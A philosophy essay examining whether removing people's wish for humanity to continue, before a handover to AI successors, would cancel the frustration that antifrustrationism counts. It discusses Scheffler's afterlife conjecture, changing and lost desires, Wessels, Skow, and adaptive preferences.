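Polls about AI are larger, but they mostly measure fear. In September 2026, 73% of US adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In an October 2025 Yahoo News survey of 1,770 US adults, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity (described in SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). That autumn, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns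 on AI risk, surveyed 2,000 US adults, and half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards.

People may give these answers only because they do not want to die, and people who trust AI completely may still want humanity to last for ever. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of US liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed. Liberals probably came to think the danger was greater, rather than coming to care much more about whether humanity continues. To measure the wish itself, a pollster would have to describe a handover in which everyone now alive lives out a full life and AI systems then carry on alone, and ask whether people would mind. The sterility question comes closest to this,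 but it does not mention AI.

### The asteroid and the infertile world

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean other people living on after one's own death. In *The Afterlife*, he asks people to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler thinks few of us would be indifferent to the asteroid just because we wouldn't be there to see it. If so, we care about more than our own experiences. He also doubts that many people would decide whether to welcome the asteroid by adding up the joy and suffering it would end. An antifrustrationist who ranks worlds by their total frustration has to do roughly this kind of sum.

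Scheffler then asks which activities would still seem worth pursuing. Cancer research clearly would not, because a cure may be decades away and its value lies mostly in helping large numbers of people over a long time. The same goes for much other science, and for political reform, new buildings and protecting the environment. Novelists and historians write for readers who would soon be gone. People who keep up a religious or musical tradition do so partly to pass it on. Fewer people would want children. Scheffler stresses that everybody's death would make these activities pointless, even though the deaths of the people engaged in them do not. Cancer researchers, for example, work cheerfully towards cures they do not expect to see.

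The asteroid is horrifying partly because it kills the people one loves. To set this aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's 1992 novel *Children of Men*, in which no child has been born anywhere for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end with the people now alive. James imagines apathy so widespread that the British government opens "national porn shops" to keep people interested in sex. Scheffler does not insist on these details. His "afterlife conjecture" is that in an infertile world people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, stop seeing reasons to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

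Scheffler admits that all this is speculation, and a novel is poor evidence of how people would behave. A sceptic could say that James's characters despair because they grew up expecting humanity to go on, just as someone who had always believed herself immortal would be devastated to learn at forty that she would die. A generation that had always known it was the last might be no more troubled than people are now by their own mortality. Scheffler doubts this, and thinks such people would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Neither side has much evidence, but the disagreement matters here because a programme that extinguished the wish would produce people who no longer expected or wanted a human future.

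Gray (2017), by contrast, argues in *Scheffler's “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive both scenarios. A researcher who gave up looking for a cure could nurse patients who were already ill, learn the cello and spend more time with friends. Her life might be as good as before, even if she had reason to mourn the end of humanity. This seems right for many people, particularly those whose work had little to do with future generations, but it is less convincing for someone who has given most of her life to one distant goal.

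Humanity will end sooner or later, as Scheffler accepts, but that alone does not make most activities pointless, because most projects do not need an endless future. Cancer research needs enough time to find a cure and enough patients to benefit from it, and an end in a billion years would leave enough of both.

The afterlife conjecture is about how people would feel if they *knew* that the end was near, but whether a desire is frustrated does not depend on what anyone feels or knows. Even if Scheffler is wrong that people would become apathetic, and the lexicographer dies content a month before humanity ends, a handover could still frustrate his wish and many others that depend on a human future.

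### What AI successors could take over

Unlike the asteroid, a handover leaves behind AI systems that might finish what people began. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it. But they suggest that if humanity were on the brink of extinction, it might be useful to envision a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on. Whether such a successor could satisfy a particular desire depends on exactly what the person wants.

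A mathematician who wants someone or something to settle a conjecture gets that wish if an AI system settles it. A composer who wants listeners might be satisfied with artificial ones, provided they really hear the music. Machines could consult a lexicographer's dictionary forever, but this would not satisfy him if he wanted children to grow up speaking the language. A cancer researcher's wish for future patients to recover and go home to their families depends on humanity continuing, whereas a wish that nobody die of cancer would be fulfilled if humanity ended, because nobody would be left to die of it.

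Desires about grandchildren, or about the survival of a people, can usually be satisfied only if human beings continue to exist. The same is true of Panickssery's preference for her own descendants, unless the change is slow enough for her to regard the result as her descendants. A successionist could therefore frustrate fewer desires by building AI that faithfully continues human projects, but would still frustrate some.

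### Removing more than one desire

Suppose a campaign of persuasion succeeds completely, so that nobody still wants humanity to continue for its own sake. The lexicographer still wants children to speak the language, and a couple still want great-grandchildren. They may not think of these as wishes about humanity, but the handover that the campaign makes way for would frustrate both. Premise 3 of the argument, that removing the wish for humanity to continue sacrifices nothing else that matters, is therefore false.

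An antifrustrationist might propose to remove the dependent desires as well, but that would be a much larger undertaking. Scheffler points out that valuing something involves being open to certain emotions about it and treating it as a source of reasons, as well as believing it to be valuable, and that it comes very close to wanting the thing to last. If Scheffler is right, nobody could take away the lexicographer's wish for the language to survive without changing his love of it. If the lexicographer felt nothing on hearing that the last speakers had stopped teaching the language to their children, he would no longer value it as he used to.

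Someone who lives for the company of friends and a good dinner might hardly notice losing the wish that humanity continue. But for a parent, a conservationist or a priest, the loss could affect most of what they do in a week and the emotions that go with it. Most of them would also object to anyone removing the wish, and that objection is a further desire to take into account.

A less drastic planner could redirect desires instead of deleting them. The cancer researcher might come to care about relieving pain now, and the conservationist about a forest that would do well without people. They would keep their energy and much of their character. But every frustrated desire would need a suitable substitute, and it is hard to think of one for the desire to have great-grandchildren.

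Scheffler expects that people would lose interest in their projects if they learned that humanity was about to end, so some of the dependent desires might disappear without anyone deliberately removing them. This would not necessarily remove the frustration, because a researcher who sees no point in going to the laboratory may still strongly wish that future patients could be cured.

### Whether the wish counts at all

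Many philosophers would say that the astronomer's wish has nothing to do with how well her life goes. Her case illustrates the scope problem for the theory that people are better off when they get what they desire. Parfit imagined a traveller who meets a stranger on a train and comes to want the stranger's illness to be cured. If the stranger recovers years later and the traveller never hears of it, the traveller does not seem to have benefited. The philosopher James Griffin complained that "one's desires spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of their objects cannot plausibly affect one's own well-being.

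Barrett describes three responses: giving up the desire theory, accepting that the traveller benefits after all, and counting only some desires towards a person's welfare. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that logically require the person to exist at the time, which would exclude any wish about what happens after one's death. Barrett proposes counting only what a person wants for his or her own sake. This would exclude the astronomer's wish and also the mother's, since she has it for her daughter's sake. The lexicographer's might still count, to the extent that he wants, for his own sake, his life's work to come to something.

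Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, rejects such restrictions. He argues that a fan who deeply wants her team to win is better off when it does, even though the desire is not about her. He excludes only wants that involve no real attraction to the thing wanted. The astronomer's wish could pass this test. But Coleman and colleagues found that a duty to protect future generations was among the reasons people most strongly endorsed for thinking extinction bad. On Heathwood's view, someone who would work to save humanity purely out of duty, without finding its survival appealing, might not have a desire that counts towards welfare.

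These theories are all about what is good *for a person*, whereas Fehige's theory ranks worlds. It avoids the scope problem because it can count the traveller's wish without implying that the traveller is better off when the stranger recovers.

Fehige's preface with Wessels and his use of the Pareto principle both suggest that he thinks preferences matter only because welfare does. If so, he cannot avoid the problem so easily. An antifrustrationist who holds this view has to decide which preferences bear on a person's welfare. Counting them all raises another problem, because a fanatic's wish that distant strangers follow his religion would then count in proportion to its strength.

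But excluding impersonal wishes would not protect humanity from the argument. If the astronomer's wish does not count, frustrating it does not make the world worse, so the successionist does not need to extinguish it. He could openly override it while she still had it, and would have to consider only what people want for themselves.

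## Whether removing a desire cancels its frustration

Under premise 2, a handover does not frustrate a desire that people have already lost. A successionist who gets everyone to stop wanting humanity to continue has achieved something only if this premise is true. It sounds obvious for a craving or a whim, but it is less obvious for a wish about the distant future, because events may satisfy or frustrate such a wish long after people form it, and it is unclear why they must still have it by then.

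### A hundred people

Suppose that humanity consists of a hundred people. Each wants humanity to continue, with a strength of 5, and has other desires that only a human future can satisfy, such as a desire for great-grandchildren, with a combined strength of 2. Across all hundred people, the wish for humanity to continue has a total strength of 500, and the other desires have a total strength of 200. Everyone formed these desires in the same year. AI systems could replace humanity forty years later, when all hundred are still alive. If humanity continues instead, later generations will have frustrated desires of their own, with a total strength of 300.

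The example assumes that the AI successors would have no frustrated desires, which favors the successionist's case. It also leaves out any wish people might have not to be tampered with, which would count against removing their desire for humanity to continue.

If humanity continues, the hundred get what they want, but later frustrations bring the badness of the world to 300. Replacing the hundred openly prevents those later frustrations but frustrates all their present desires, so the badness is 700. If somebody removes those desires before replacing the hundred, and removed desires stop counting, the badness is 0.

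An antifrustrationist who accepts premise 2 has to rank removal first because of the later generations' 300. Without it, removal and fulfilment would tie at 0.

Whether removal scores 0 depends on how desires count over time. Under the overlap requirement, a desire counts as satisfied or frustrated only if the person still has it when the wanted thing happens or fails to happen, so removal leaves nothing to frustrate. Alternatively, a desire about the future might already be frustrated while people have it, if the future won't turn out as they want. Its badness is then its strength multiplied by its duration. If the badness of all these desires being frustrated for the full forty years is 700, removing them after ten years leaves a quarter of that, or 175. A third possibility is that past desires count in full no matter when people lost them, in which case removal still scores 700, no better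 than open replacement.

| What happens | Overlap requirement | Strength times duration | Past desires count in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Open replacement | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| All these desires removed after ten years, then replacement | 0 | 175 | 700 |
| Only the continuation wish removed after ten years, then replacement | 200 | 325 | 700 |

In the last row, a campaigner removes people's wish for humanity to continue but leaves them wanting great-grandchildren. If duration matters, the continuation wish still contributes 125 and the dependent desires contribute 200, which together make replacement slightly worse than survival.

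### Rock and roll on a fiftieth birthday

The main reason to accept the overlap requirement is that people change their minds. The philosopher Richard Brandt defended a desire theory of well-being in 1979 but gave it up a few years later because he saw no satisfactory way to handle such changes. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) gives the example of a man who has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, his tastes change and he wants easy listening instead. If every desire counts no matter when he had it, decades of wanting rock and roll seem to outweigh a week of wanting easy listening, and his friends should play him music he no longer likes.

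Counting only a person's present desires would not work either. Someone may want to play pushpin, a trivial children's game, today but want poetry every day from tomorrow until he dies. Giving him pushpin for life would be a poor way to benefit him. Some philosophers appeal to what people would want if they were fully informed, hoping that such desires would be stable, but Heathwood points out that a fully informed person could still change his mind. He instead counts a desire as satisfied only when a person gets something while wanting it. On this view, the man at the party benefits from easy listening, and the man who wants pushpin only today benefits from years of poetry.

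Abandoned childhood wishes also support the overlap requirement. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on how desire theories should treat changes of desire, mentions children who want to be astronauts and lose the wish as they grow up. Judged by their earlier desires, this change looks like a mistake, because people who stop wanting to go into space are less likely to get there. By that standard, almost everyone was wrong to outgrow their childhood wishes. Under the overlap requirement, an adult who lost the wish and never became an astronaut has no reason to regret that.

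A more theoretical argument starts from the idea that something can be good or bad for people only if they can care about it. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) counts this as one attraction of considering how strong a desire is when it is fulfilled or frustrated. If a woman no longer cares what happens to humanity, it is hard to explain to her why its end would be bad for her. Bykvist (2006) holds a related view. In *Prudence for changing selves*, he imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she does not. He concludes that what counts is how people feel about a life while they are leading it.

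Removing people's wish for humanity to continue may help the campaigner less than it seems to. *The Desire Machine* attributes to Bykvist the principle that one life is better for a person than another if she would want the first more while leading it than she would want the second while leading it. People who want humanity to continue, and know that it will, may want their lives much more than people the campaigner has made indifferent. An antifrustrationist cannot appeal to this difference, because it lies in satisfied desires and antifrustrationists count only frustrated ones.

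Heathwood's solution gives other desire theorists a similar reason to leave people's wishes alone. If people benefit only from getting something while they still want it, someone who loses a desire that was about to be satisfied loses the benefit. Antifrustrationists would not count this as a loss, because they don't think satisfying a desire is a benefit.

### A wish that nobody could have in time

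The overlap requirement is easy to apply to a birthday party, where the man either wants the music while it plays or doesn't. It is harder to apply to the wish that humanity continue, because the people who have that wish are human. Humanity has not ended while any of them is alive, so none of them will be left to have the wish once it ends. If a desire can be frustrated only while somebody has it, humanity's end could never frustrate a person's wish that humanity continue. Open replacement would then not frustrate the 500's wish, and nobody would need to remove it.

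Hardly anyone would accept this. Heathwood admits that his notion of wanting and getting at the same time is "less than perfectly clear", particularly for present desires about the future or the past. He doesn't pursue the problem because he prefers another theory, on which people are better off when they *believe* their desires are satisfied. That theory deals easily with desires about the future, but it implies that a convincing lie would be as good for the hundred as survival would.

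A defender of the overlap requirement could say that a wish is frustrated if people still have it when the outcome becomes certain. The scores in the table are based on this view, with the outcome becoming certain at the handover. But suppose that in the fifth year engineers start an unstoppable process that will replace humanity in the fortieth. By this standard the wish is already frustrated in the fifth year, so a campaigner would have to remove it before the engineers began to prevent its frustration. The defender has also accepted that a later event can frustrate a desire now, so it is no longer obvious why the frustration should begin only when that event becomes certain. If humanity was always going to be replaced, the wish might have been frustrated from the start.

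Desires that people lose at the last minute also pose a problem for the overlap requirement. Suppose the hundred want humanity to continue for forty years, and on the last evening somebody puts a drug in their water that makes them indifferent. Under the overlap requirement, this does as much good as removing the wish in the first year. Mariqueo-Russell raises a similar difficulty about desires that merely weaken. If only a desire's strength at the moment of fulfilment counts, somebody whose desire to finish a book fades just before she finishes it gains much less than if she had finished minutes earlier. Satisfying a strong passing desire, such as the urge to shout at another driver in a fit of rage, might do her more good than finishing the book.

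Mariqueo-Russell proposes that a desire's average strength and how long a person has it should both matter. The proposal is compatible with counting lost desires and with ignoring them. But combined with the overlap requirement, it gives too much weight to a small difference in what people feel on one evening. If the drug reduced each person's wish from 5 to almost nothing, the average over forty years would stay close to 5, and the handover would be nearly as bad as before. If the drug removed the wish completely, the handover would not frustrate it at all.

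The machine in *The Desire Machine* alters people's brains so that they want everything that actually happens. They then approve of the world as it is, have no motive to change anything, and sink into lethargy. The paper uses this case against theories on which satisfied desires are good. The case is just as awkward for an antifrustrationist who accepts the overlap requirement, because people who leave the machine have no frustrated desires and their earlier desires no longer count. Removing the wish for humanity to continue is a much smaller change, but the reason for thinking it harmless is the same.

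### Wishes that lapse with the appetite

Many ordinary changes of mind can be explained more simply, without the overlap requirement. If a woman wants to have an ice cream this evening, she probably wants it only if she still feels like one then. If she loses her appetite and eats none, her desire has not been frustrated. Parfit describes such desires as conditional on their own persistence. His example is someone who wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still feels like it then.

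In an article for the journal *Mind*, Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley make conditions part of their definition of desire. On their view, a desire relates a person to two propositions, one for what the person wants and one for the condition under which the desire applies. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, explains their comparison with a conditional bet, which is called off with no winner or loser if its condition fails. Similarly, a desire for ice cream is cancelled when the appetite goes, so it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. A cancelled desire would not make a world worse, so an antifrustrationist can accept this account without changing the theory.

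Chappell suggests testing whether a desire is conditional by asking the person who still has it. Asked whether she wants ice cream this evening even if she no longer feels like it, she would naturally answer, "Of course not!" He also warns against treating too many desires as conditional. If someone wants tea if there is sugar, and there is none, it is more plausible to say that she wanted tea with sugar and was disappointed. And someone who gives up making a friend happy to avoid a terrible disaster still wants the friend to be happy. Avoiding the disaster outweighs that desire but doesn't cancel it, so the friend's unhappiness remains something to regret.

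We can also ask whether the hundred, before anyone tampers with their desires, want humanity to continue even if they stop caring about it. No pollster seems to have asked this, but most people would probably say yes. The mother wants her daughter to have doctors even if she herself stops wanting this, because the daughter will need them whatever her mother feels. The astronomer has hopes for humanity in ten thousand years, though she knows she won't be around then to hope for anything. Wanting an ice cream is different, because the ice cream would be pointless for someone without an appetite.

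Some people might attach a different condition, wanting humanity to continue unless people freely decide otherwise. Suppose twenty of the hundred do. If everyone freely changed their minds, these twenty wishes would be cancelled, and their combined strength of 100 would drop out of the sum. Replacement would then score 600 instead of 700, even if past desires counted in full. But a change of mind caused by a secret drug or a campaign of deception would hardly be free, so it would not meet their condition.

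A successionist might suggest that people have a single desire, that humanity continue and that they keep caring about it, much as someone might want tea with sugar. That would be worse for the plan, because making people stop caring would immediately frustrate the desire.

People sometimes foresee that they may stop wanting something, and want it to happen even if they do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman of the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He knows that his socialist ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. If he becomes a contented landowner, he may not regret losing his ideals. But that would not cancel what his younger self wanted, which was for the peasants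 to have the land whatever he later came to think.

### Anna's sideboard

The philosopher Ulla Wessels, Fehige's co-editor, gives a full defence of counting lost desires in *Über Wünsche von gestern, die nicht mehr Wünsche von heute sind* ("On yesterday's wishes that are no longer today's"; Wessels, 2018). In her example, Anna at thirty wants a Biedermeier sideboard for her fiftieth birthday, but by then she wants the complete works of Schopenhauer instead. Wessels thinks a friend who gives Anna the sideboard does her *some* good, though perhaps not on balance.

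First, Anna wants at thirty to have the sideboard at fifty, so getting it is part of what makes things go well for her at thirty. Second, how well her whole life goes depends on how well things go for her at each time in it. The sideboard therefore makes her life better in one respect. Most of the essay defends the first step, because the second is fairly uncontroversial.

Wessels stipulates that Anna wants the sideboard whether or not she still wants it at fifty, and concedes that this is unrealistic for furniture. The Swedish philosopher Dan Egonsson gives a better example, in which a person with refined manners has a brain disease that will gradually make him vulgar. He may want to behave politely in the later stages even if, by then, he no longer wants to. Similarly, a person who learned that somebody was about to make him indifferent to humanity's future might want humanity to continue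 even if he stopped wanting it to. He would have no reason to think that his wish should count for less because somebody was about to remove it.

One objection is that Anna's wish is over by the time anyone could fulfil it. Wessels replies that this is also true of wishes about what happens after death. She wants colourful flowers on her grave, and thinks her relatives would harm her if they ordered ivy, even though she would never know. If a wish can count after the person has died, being past does not by itself disqualify it. The same reply applies to the wish for humanity to continue.

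An event could make things worse for people years before it happens, though this may seem mysterious. Wessels compares this with a weather forecast. If someone predicts on Monday that it will rain in Münster on Tuesday, Tuesday's rain makes the prediction true on Monday, without changing anything that happened that day. In the same way, a handover in the fortieth year could make it true that the hundred had a frustrated desire in the tenth, without causing any change in them then.

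Unlike the dead, however, Anna changed her mind. Wessels treats the earlier and later Anna rather like two people. If Hans wants the sun not to shine, sunshine is still good for Peter, who wants it. Similarly, what Anna wants at fifty does not alter what was good for her at thirty. This is the weakest part of the defence, because Anna seems to have some authority over her own wishes that Hans does not have over Peter's. When a person decides on reflection that a sideboard was a silly thing to want, it is natural to say that she has taken the wish back.

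But if lost desires stop counting because people have taken them back, that reason does not apply to every lost desire. A person who finds good reasons to welcome AI successors may have taken back her wish that humanity continue, but a person who loses the wish because somebody put a drug in the water has not. Neither Premise 2 nor the overlap requirement makes an exception for desires removed in this way.

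### What the lost wish has to outweigh

Wessels does not recommend delivering the sideboard, because Anna now wants the Schopenhauer and would not enjoy living with unwanted furniture. Another reason is that at thirty she probably also wanted her later wishes to be satisfied, whatever they might be, while at fifty she is more or less indifferent to her earlier ones.

This also answers Brandt. The man who no longer likes rock and roll should get easy listening because he will want it at the party and enjoy it. These reasons may outweigh his old desire, so the case does not show that the old desire has no weight.

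Removing the hundred people's wish makes them indifferent to whether humanity continues, but it does not make them want humanity to end. If humanity survived, they would not be stuck with something they disliked, as Anna would be with the sideboard. So the usual examples of changed tastes support the overlap requirement less than they seem to, at least when a wish disappears and no opposite wish replaces it.

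A campaigner might then also make people want humanity to end. Suppose this new desire has a total strength of 900. If past desires count in full, humanity's survival would now score 1,200, because it would frustrate the new desire as well as the desires of later generations, while the handover would score only 700. Once people had changed, there would be a strong case for the handover. But leaving them alone would have scored 300. The new desire makes survival worse without making the handover better, so it gives no reason to carry out the campaign.

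A fairer test of whether lost desires count uses a person who has become indifferent. Suppose a boy of seven wants to find a red bicycle in his garage on his fortieth birthday, whatever he may want by then. At forty he does not care about bicycles either way, and a friend could easily leave one there. Few people would think that the friend does him any good, but Wessels would have to say that the bicycle helps a little. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a talk published by the University of Oxford, goes further. It considers past desires about the present that were not conditional on the person still having them, and argues that desire theorists must reject the view that fulfilling these desires contributes to well-being. The talk is arguing against the philosopher H. E. Baber, who accepts that view.

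In another of Parfit's cases, a man spends fifty years working and giving money to save Venice, and wants the city saved even if he later stops caring about it. Then his taste in architecture changes and he loses interest. If Venice sinks the following year, it is much harder to say that nothing he wanted has been frustrated. The boy wanted the bicycle only for himself, whereas the man cared about the city. The wish for humanity to continue is much more like the man's wish than the boy's. But most readers would mind losing Venice for other reasons, which may influence their judgment of the man's lost desire.

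### Lisa's pill

Wessels had already written about changing desires in *Ex-post-Präferenzen* (Wessels, 1997), which asks how to choose between different histories that a person's desires might have. The article measures satisfaction in a way that is consistent with premise 1. In the acknowledgements, Wessels says that many of the ideas were worked out in close collaboration with Fehige.

The article examines a proposal by the moral philosopher R. M. Hare to judge such choices by what people would rationally prefer afterwards. Wessels imagines a woman who could become an expert on the painter Vermeer or on the poet Novalis. She is indifferent beforehand, but whichever she becomes, she will be equally glad of it. Hare's proposal then implies that people ought to make her a Vermeer scholar, because she would prefer that afterwards, and that they ought to make her a Novalis scholar instead, for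 the same reason. They cannot do both, so the proposal contradicts itself.

The same difficulty affects anyone who defends removing the continuation wish on the grounds that nobody will mind afterwards. The hundred will have no complaint about the handover if the wish is gone, but they will be glad if it is left alone and humanity survives, so the people in each outcome will approve of it. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the general problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it change.

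One could try to avoid the contradiction by requiring rational people to prefer whichever history gives them the most satisfaction. Wessels finds this unconvincing because most people would refuse to be brainwashed into having desires that are easier to satisfy, and this refusal is not obviously irrational. Wessels imagines Lisa, who says she wants to live with Hans but is ready at any moment to take a pill that replaces this wish with one that brings more satisfaction. One could say that Lisa does not really want to live with Hans except as a means to satisfaction.

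Similarly, suppose a person would be just as pleased to lose her wish for humanity to continue as to see it granted. She seems to care less about humanity continuing than about avoiding disappointment. People who really have the wish would rather see it granted, because only then does humanity continue.

An antifrustrationist can accept this description of what people want and still rank the two outcomes equally. Lisa's case does not refute premise 2, because it is about what it is to want something, and a theory about how good worlds are does not have to agree with the preferences of the people in them. In the essay about Anna, which bears on that premise more directly, Wessels argues that an unfulfilled wish makes a person worse off whenever she has it. An antifrustrationist could accept this, but Wessels also thinks that a fulfilled wish makes her better off.

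### How much a lost wish counts

If lost desires do count, the next question is how much. Wessels leaves this open, because the argument about Anna requires only that her life goes better overall if it goes better at one time. That premise is compatible with weighting a wish by how long she had it and with counting it in full.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, sets out a theory that values a period of satisfied or frustrated desire by multiplying the desire's intensity by the period's length. Suppose a man now wants chocolate cake on his next birthday, and will get it, but will no longer want it by then. On this theory his desire is satisfied *now*, and he is better off for as long as he has the desire. Skow notes that some people who share his general approach will want to exclude such cases. An antifrustrationist can adopt the theory's account of frustration and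 give satisfaction no value.

Skow's theory gives a time for the benefit or harm, which is difficult on other ways of counting lost desires. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, describes someone who wants in January 2010 to climb Mount Everest during 2012, develops an aversion to the idea in 2011, and is then forced to climb it anyway. If the climb benefits him, it is difficult to say when. A natural answer is that it benefits him at no particular time, but this is a problem for anyone who thinks that benefits occur at particular times. On Skow's theory, he benefits while he still wants to go, and a handover would likewise be bad for the hundred during the ten years in which they wanted humanity to continue.

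Weighting desires by duration also handles childhood wishes sensibly, since a month of wanting to be an astronaut counts for far less than a wish that lasts from age seven to seventy. But it undervalues some desires that people form late in life. An old man might spend his last afternoon desperately wanting to be buried next to his wife. If the strength of a desire is multiplied by its duration, this wish could count for less than a mild preference for window seats that he had for fifty years, though the burial surely matters more.

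In the example, frustrating the hundred people's desires adds 17.5 to the badness of the world for each year they have them. Removing them all after ten years gives a score of 175, which is still better than the 300 for survival. The scores are equal at a little over seventeen years, after which removing the desires and then replacing humanity is worse than letting humanity continue. A successionist who accepted this theory would have a reason to act early.

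Even early removal does not cancel the frustration completely. When the campaigner removes the wish, people have already held it for ten years, and their desire during those years is still frustrated if humanity ends, but not if it survives. So premise 2 is false on this theory, though removal reduces the frustration enough that replacement still ranks above survival.

Counting past desires in full would protect the hundred better and give the old man's burial its proper weight. It also fits Singer's ledger, since a debt does not shrink when the creditor forgets it. The difficulty is that nearly everyone would carry many debits from childhood. If a girl wants to be a vet for a week, then a pirate, and becomes neither, she would permanently have two frustrated desires, each as bad as if she had wanted it all her life. Some childhood desires are no doubt conditional on the child still wanting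 the thing later, but children can also be emphatic that they will always want it.

Mariqueo-Russell's combination of average strength and length of time is perhaps the most promising basis for a compromise. It could make long-standing wishes count for more than passing ones without always doubling the badness when the time doubles. Applied to lost desires, it would give removal a score between 0 and 700, depending on how much weight it gave to length of time. The wish for humanity to continue would count for a fair amount, because many people have it for most of their lives.

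Survival could still rank below replacement, because the 300 for later generations is invented and a long human future could contain far more frustration than the hundred could feel on their own account. If 300 were the total for each century, survival's score would exceed 700 after about 233 years. Even someone who counted every past desire in full would then have to rank replacement above survival. Removing the wish beforehand would not change this ranking, because replacing people openly, while they still wanted humanity to continue, would already be better than survival.

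## Adaptive preferences and giving up a wish that cannot be granted

People often stop wanting things because they cannot have them, and many are better off for it. If people are better off giving up their wish for humanity to continue once its end is unavoidable, a successionist might ask what is wrong with getting them to give it up a little earlier. Philosophers have discussed similar changes since the 1980s as "adaptive preferences", which people form or lose in response to the options they have.

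### The fox and the grapes

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. In La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares that they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether this wasn't better than complaining. In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983; chapter reissued in 2016), Elster uses the fable to challenge utilitarians. He asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if their wants depend on what they can get. A utilitarian who consults the fox's preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preferences can hardly justify keeping them from him.

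In a preface to the book, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the fox makes a mistake about the grapes and someone can adapt without making any mistake. The fox might have stopped wanting the grapes, or come to want not to eat them. People could lose the wish for humanity to continue in the same three ways. They might falsely believe that a human future would be wretched, become indifferent to it, or come to want humanity to end.

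Elster distinguishes the fox's change of mind from deliberate character planning. The fox changes through a blind causal process that works "behind his back", whereas a Stoic or a Buddhist may decide to want only what the world provides and train for years to achieve this, which seems perfectly rational. Elster begins the chapter with the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it did not rest on an illusion about the grapes. For Kolm, the illusion to expose is desire itself. Elster also thought his own earlier work had been too enthusiastic about people choosing their characters. Someone who decided to stop wanting humanity to continue might therefore fail.

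Holton finds two objections to utilitarianism in the book. First, if people could adapt to anything, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so utilitarianism could not guide our choices. Second, the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he coped without them. Both objections also apply to antifrustrationism. If a drug could make people indifferent to any outcome, every outcome could have a badness of 0. If the fox has stopped wanting the grapes, an antifrustrationist can still say that he would have been better off with them, but only because he is starving and so has another frustrated desire. If he had just eaten, an antifrustrationist would find it hard to say what was wrong with his losing the grapes.

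### People who have learned to want little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are concerned with people, especially women in poor countries, who have adapted to conditions they should not have to live in. If we consider only these people's preferences, we may take those preferences as a reason to leave the conditions alone. If a woman has never hoped to learn to read, her lack of interest in school does not show that she is well off without it. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should judge people's lives by an objective list of capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be.

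This objection is more serious for antifrustrationism than for the total preference view. On the total preference view, a woman who wants little and gets it has only a little satisfaction, and would be better off wanting more if she could get it. An antifrustrationist has to regard her life as nearly perfect.

Breakey replies in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that Sen and Nussbaum's examples often don't involve changed preferences. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with. Vasanti hates the abuse and has resigned herself to it rather than come to prefer it, so an antifrustrationist can count her wish for it to stop as frustrated. The woman who no longer wants to read is a harder case, because she has no frustrated wish to count.

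Breakey distinguishes several changes that are easy to confuse with losing a desire, and people who want humanity to continue could undergo any of them. They might become convinced that preferring humans to better successors is "specieist", and refuse to act on a preference they still have. They might learn from experience that nothing they do affects the development of AI, and become passive. Or they might work up a distaste for humanity by dwelling on its faults, as a rejected lover does with the person who left. Breakey thinks this kind of distaste explains many of Elster's examples, and that it disappears quickly if the desired thing becomes available. In all these cases, people still want humanity to continue, so a handover would still frustrate their wish. If protests died down after a campaign to remove the wish, that would not show that the campaign had succeeded.

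### When it is good to give up

Breakey defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, in which a person stops wanting something because the desire is unlikely to be fulfilled and is not making her happy. Unlike the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, she need not think any less of the thing itself. The name refers to the Stoics and Epicureans. The Stoic Epictetus warned that people who desire what they do not control are bound to be disappointed. Epicurus thought that tranquillity, the state of having no unmet wants, was a distinct pleasure. People who give up hopeless desires may also have less to fear and fewer conflicts between their aims.

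These benefits mostly concern how life feels, whereas an antifrustrationist counts an unmet wish as bad even if it never causes distress. Epictetus had another reason for giving up wishes. He held that anyone who can grant or refuse what a person wants has power over that person, so a Stoic who wanted only what was up to him was free of other people. If a company drugs someone to remove her wish for humanity to continue, she may be just as calm as the Stoic, but she has not become free in this sense, because the company decided what she would care about.

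The Stoics tried to find satisfaction in acting well, which does not depend on success, and they did not recommend giving up on difficult projects. An engineer working to keep humanity safe could come to want only to have done the work properly, a desire that humanity's end would not frustrate. But many people would find this a poor substitute for what they wanted.

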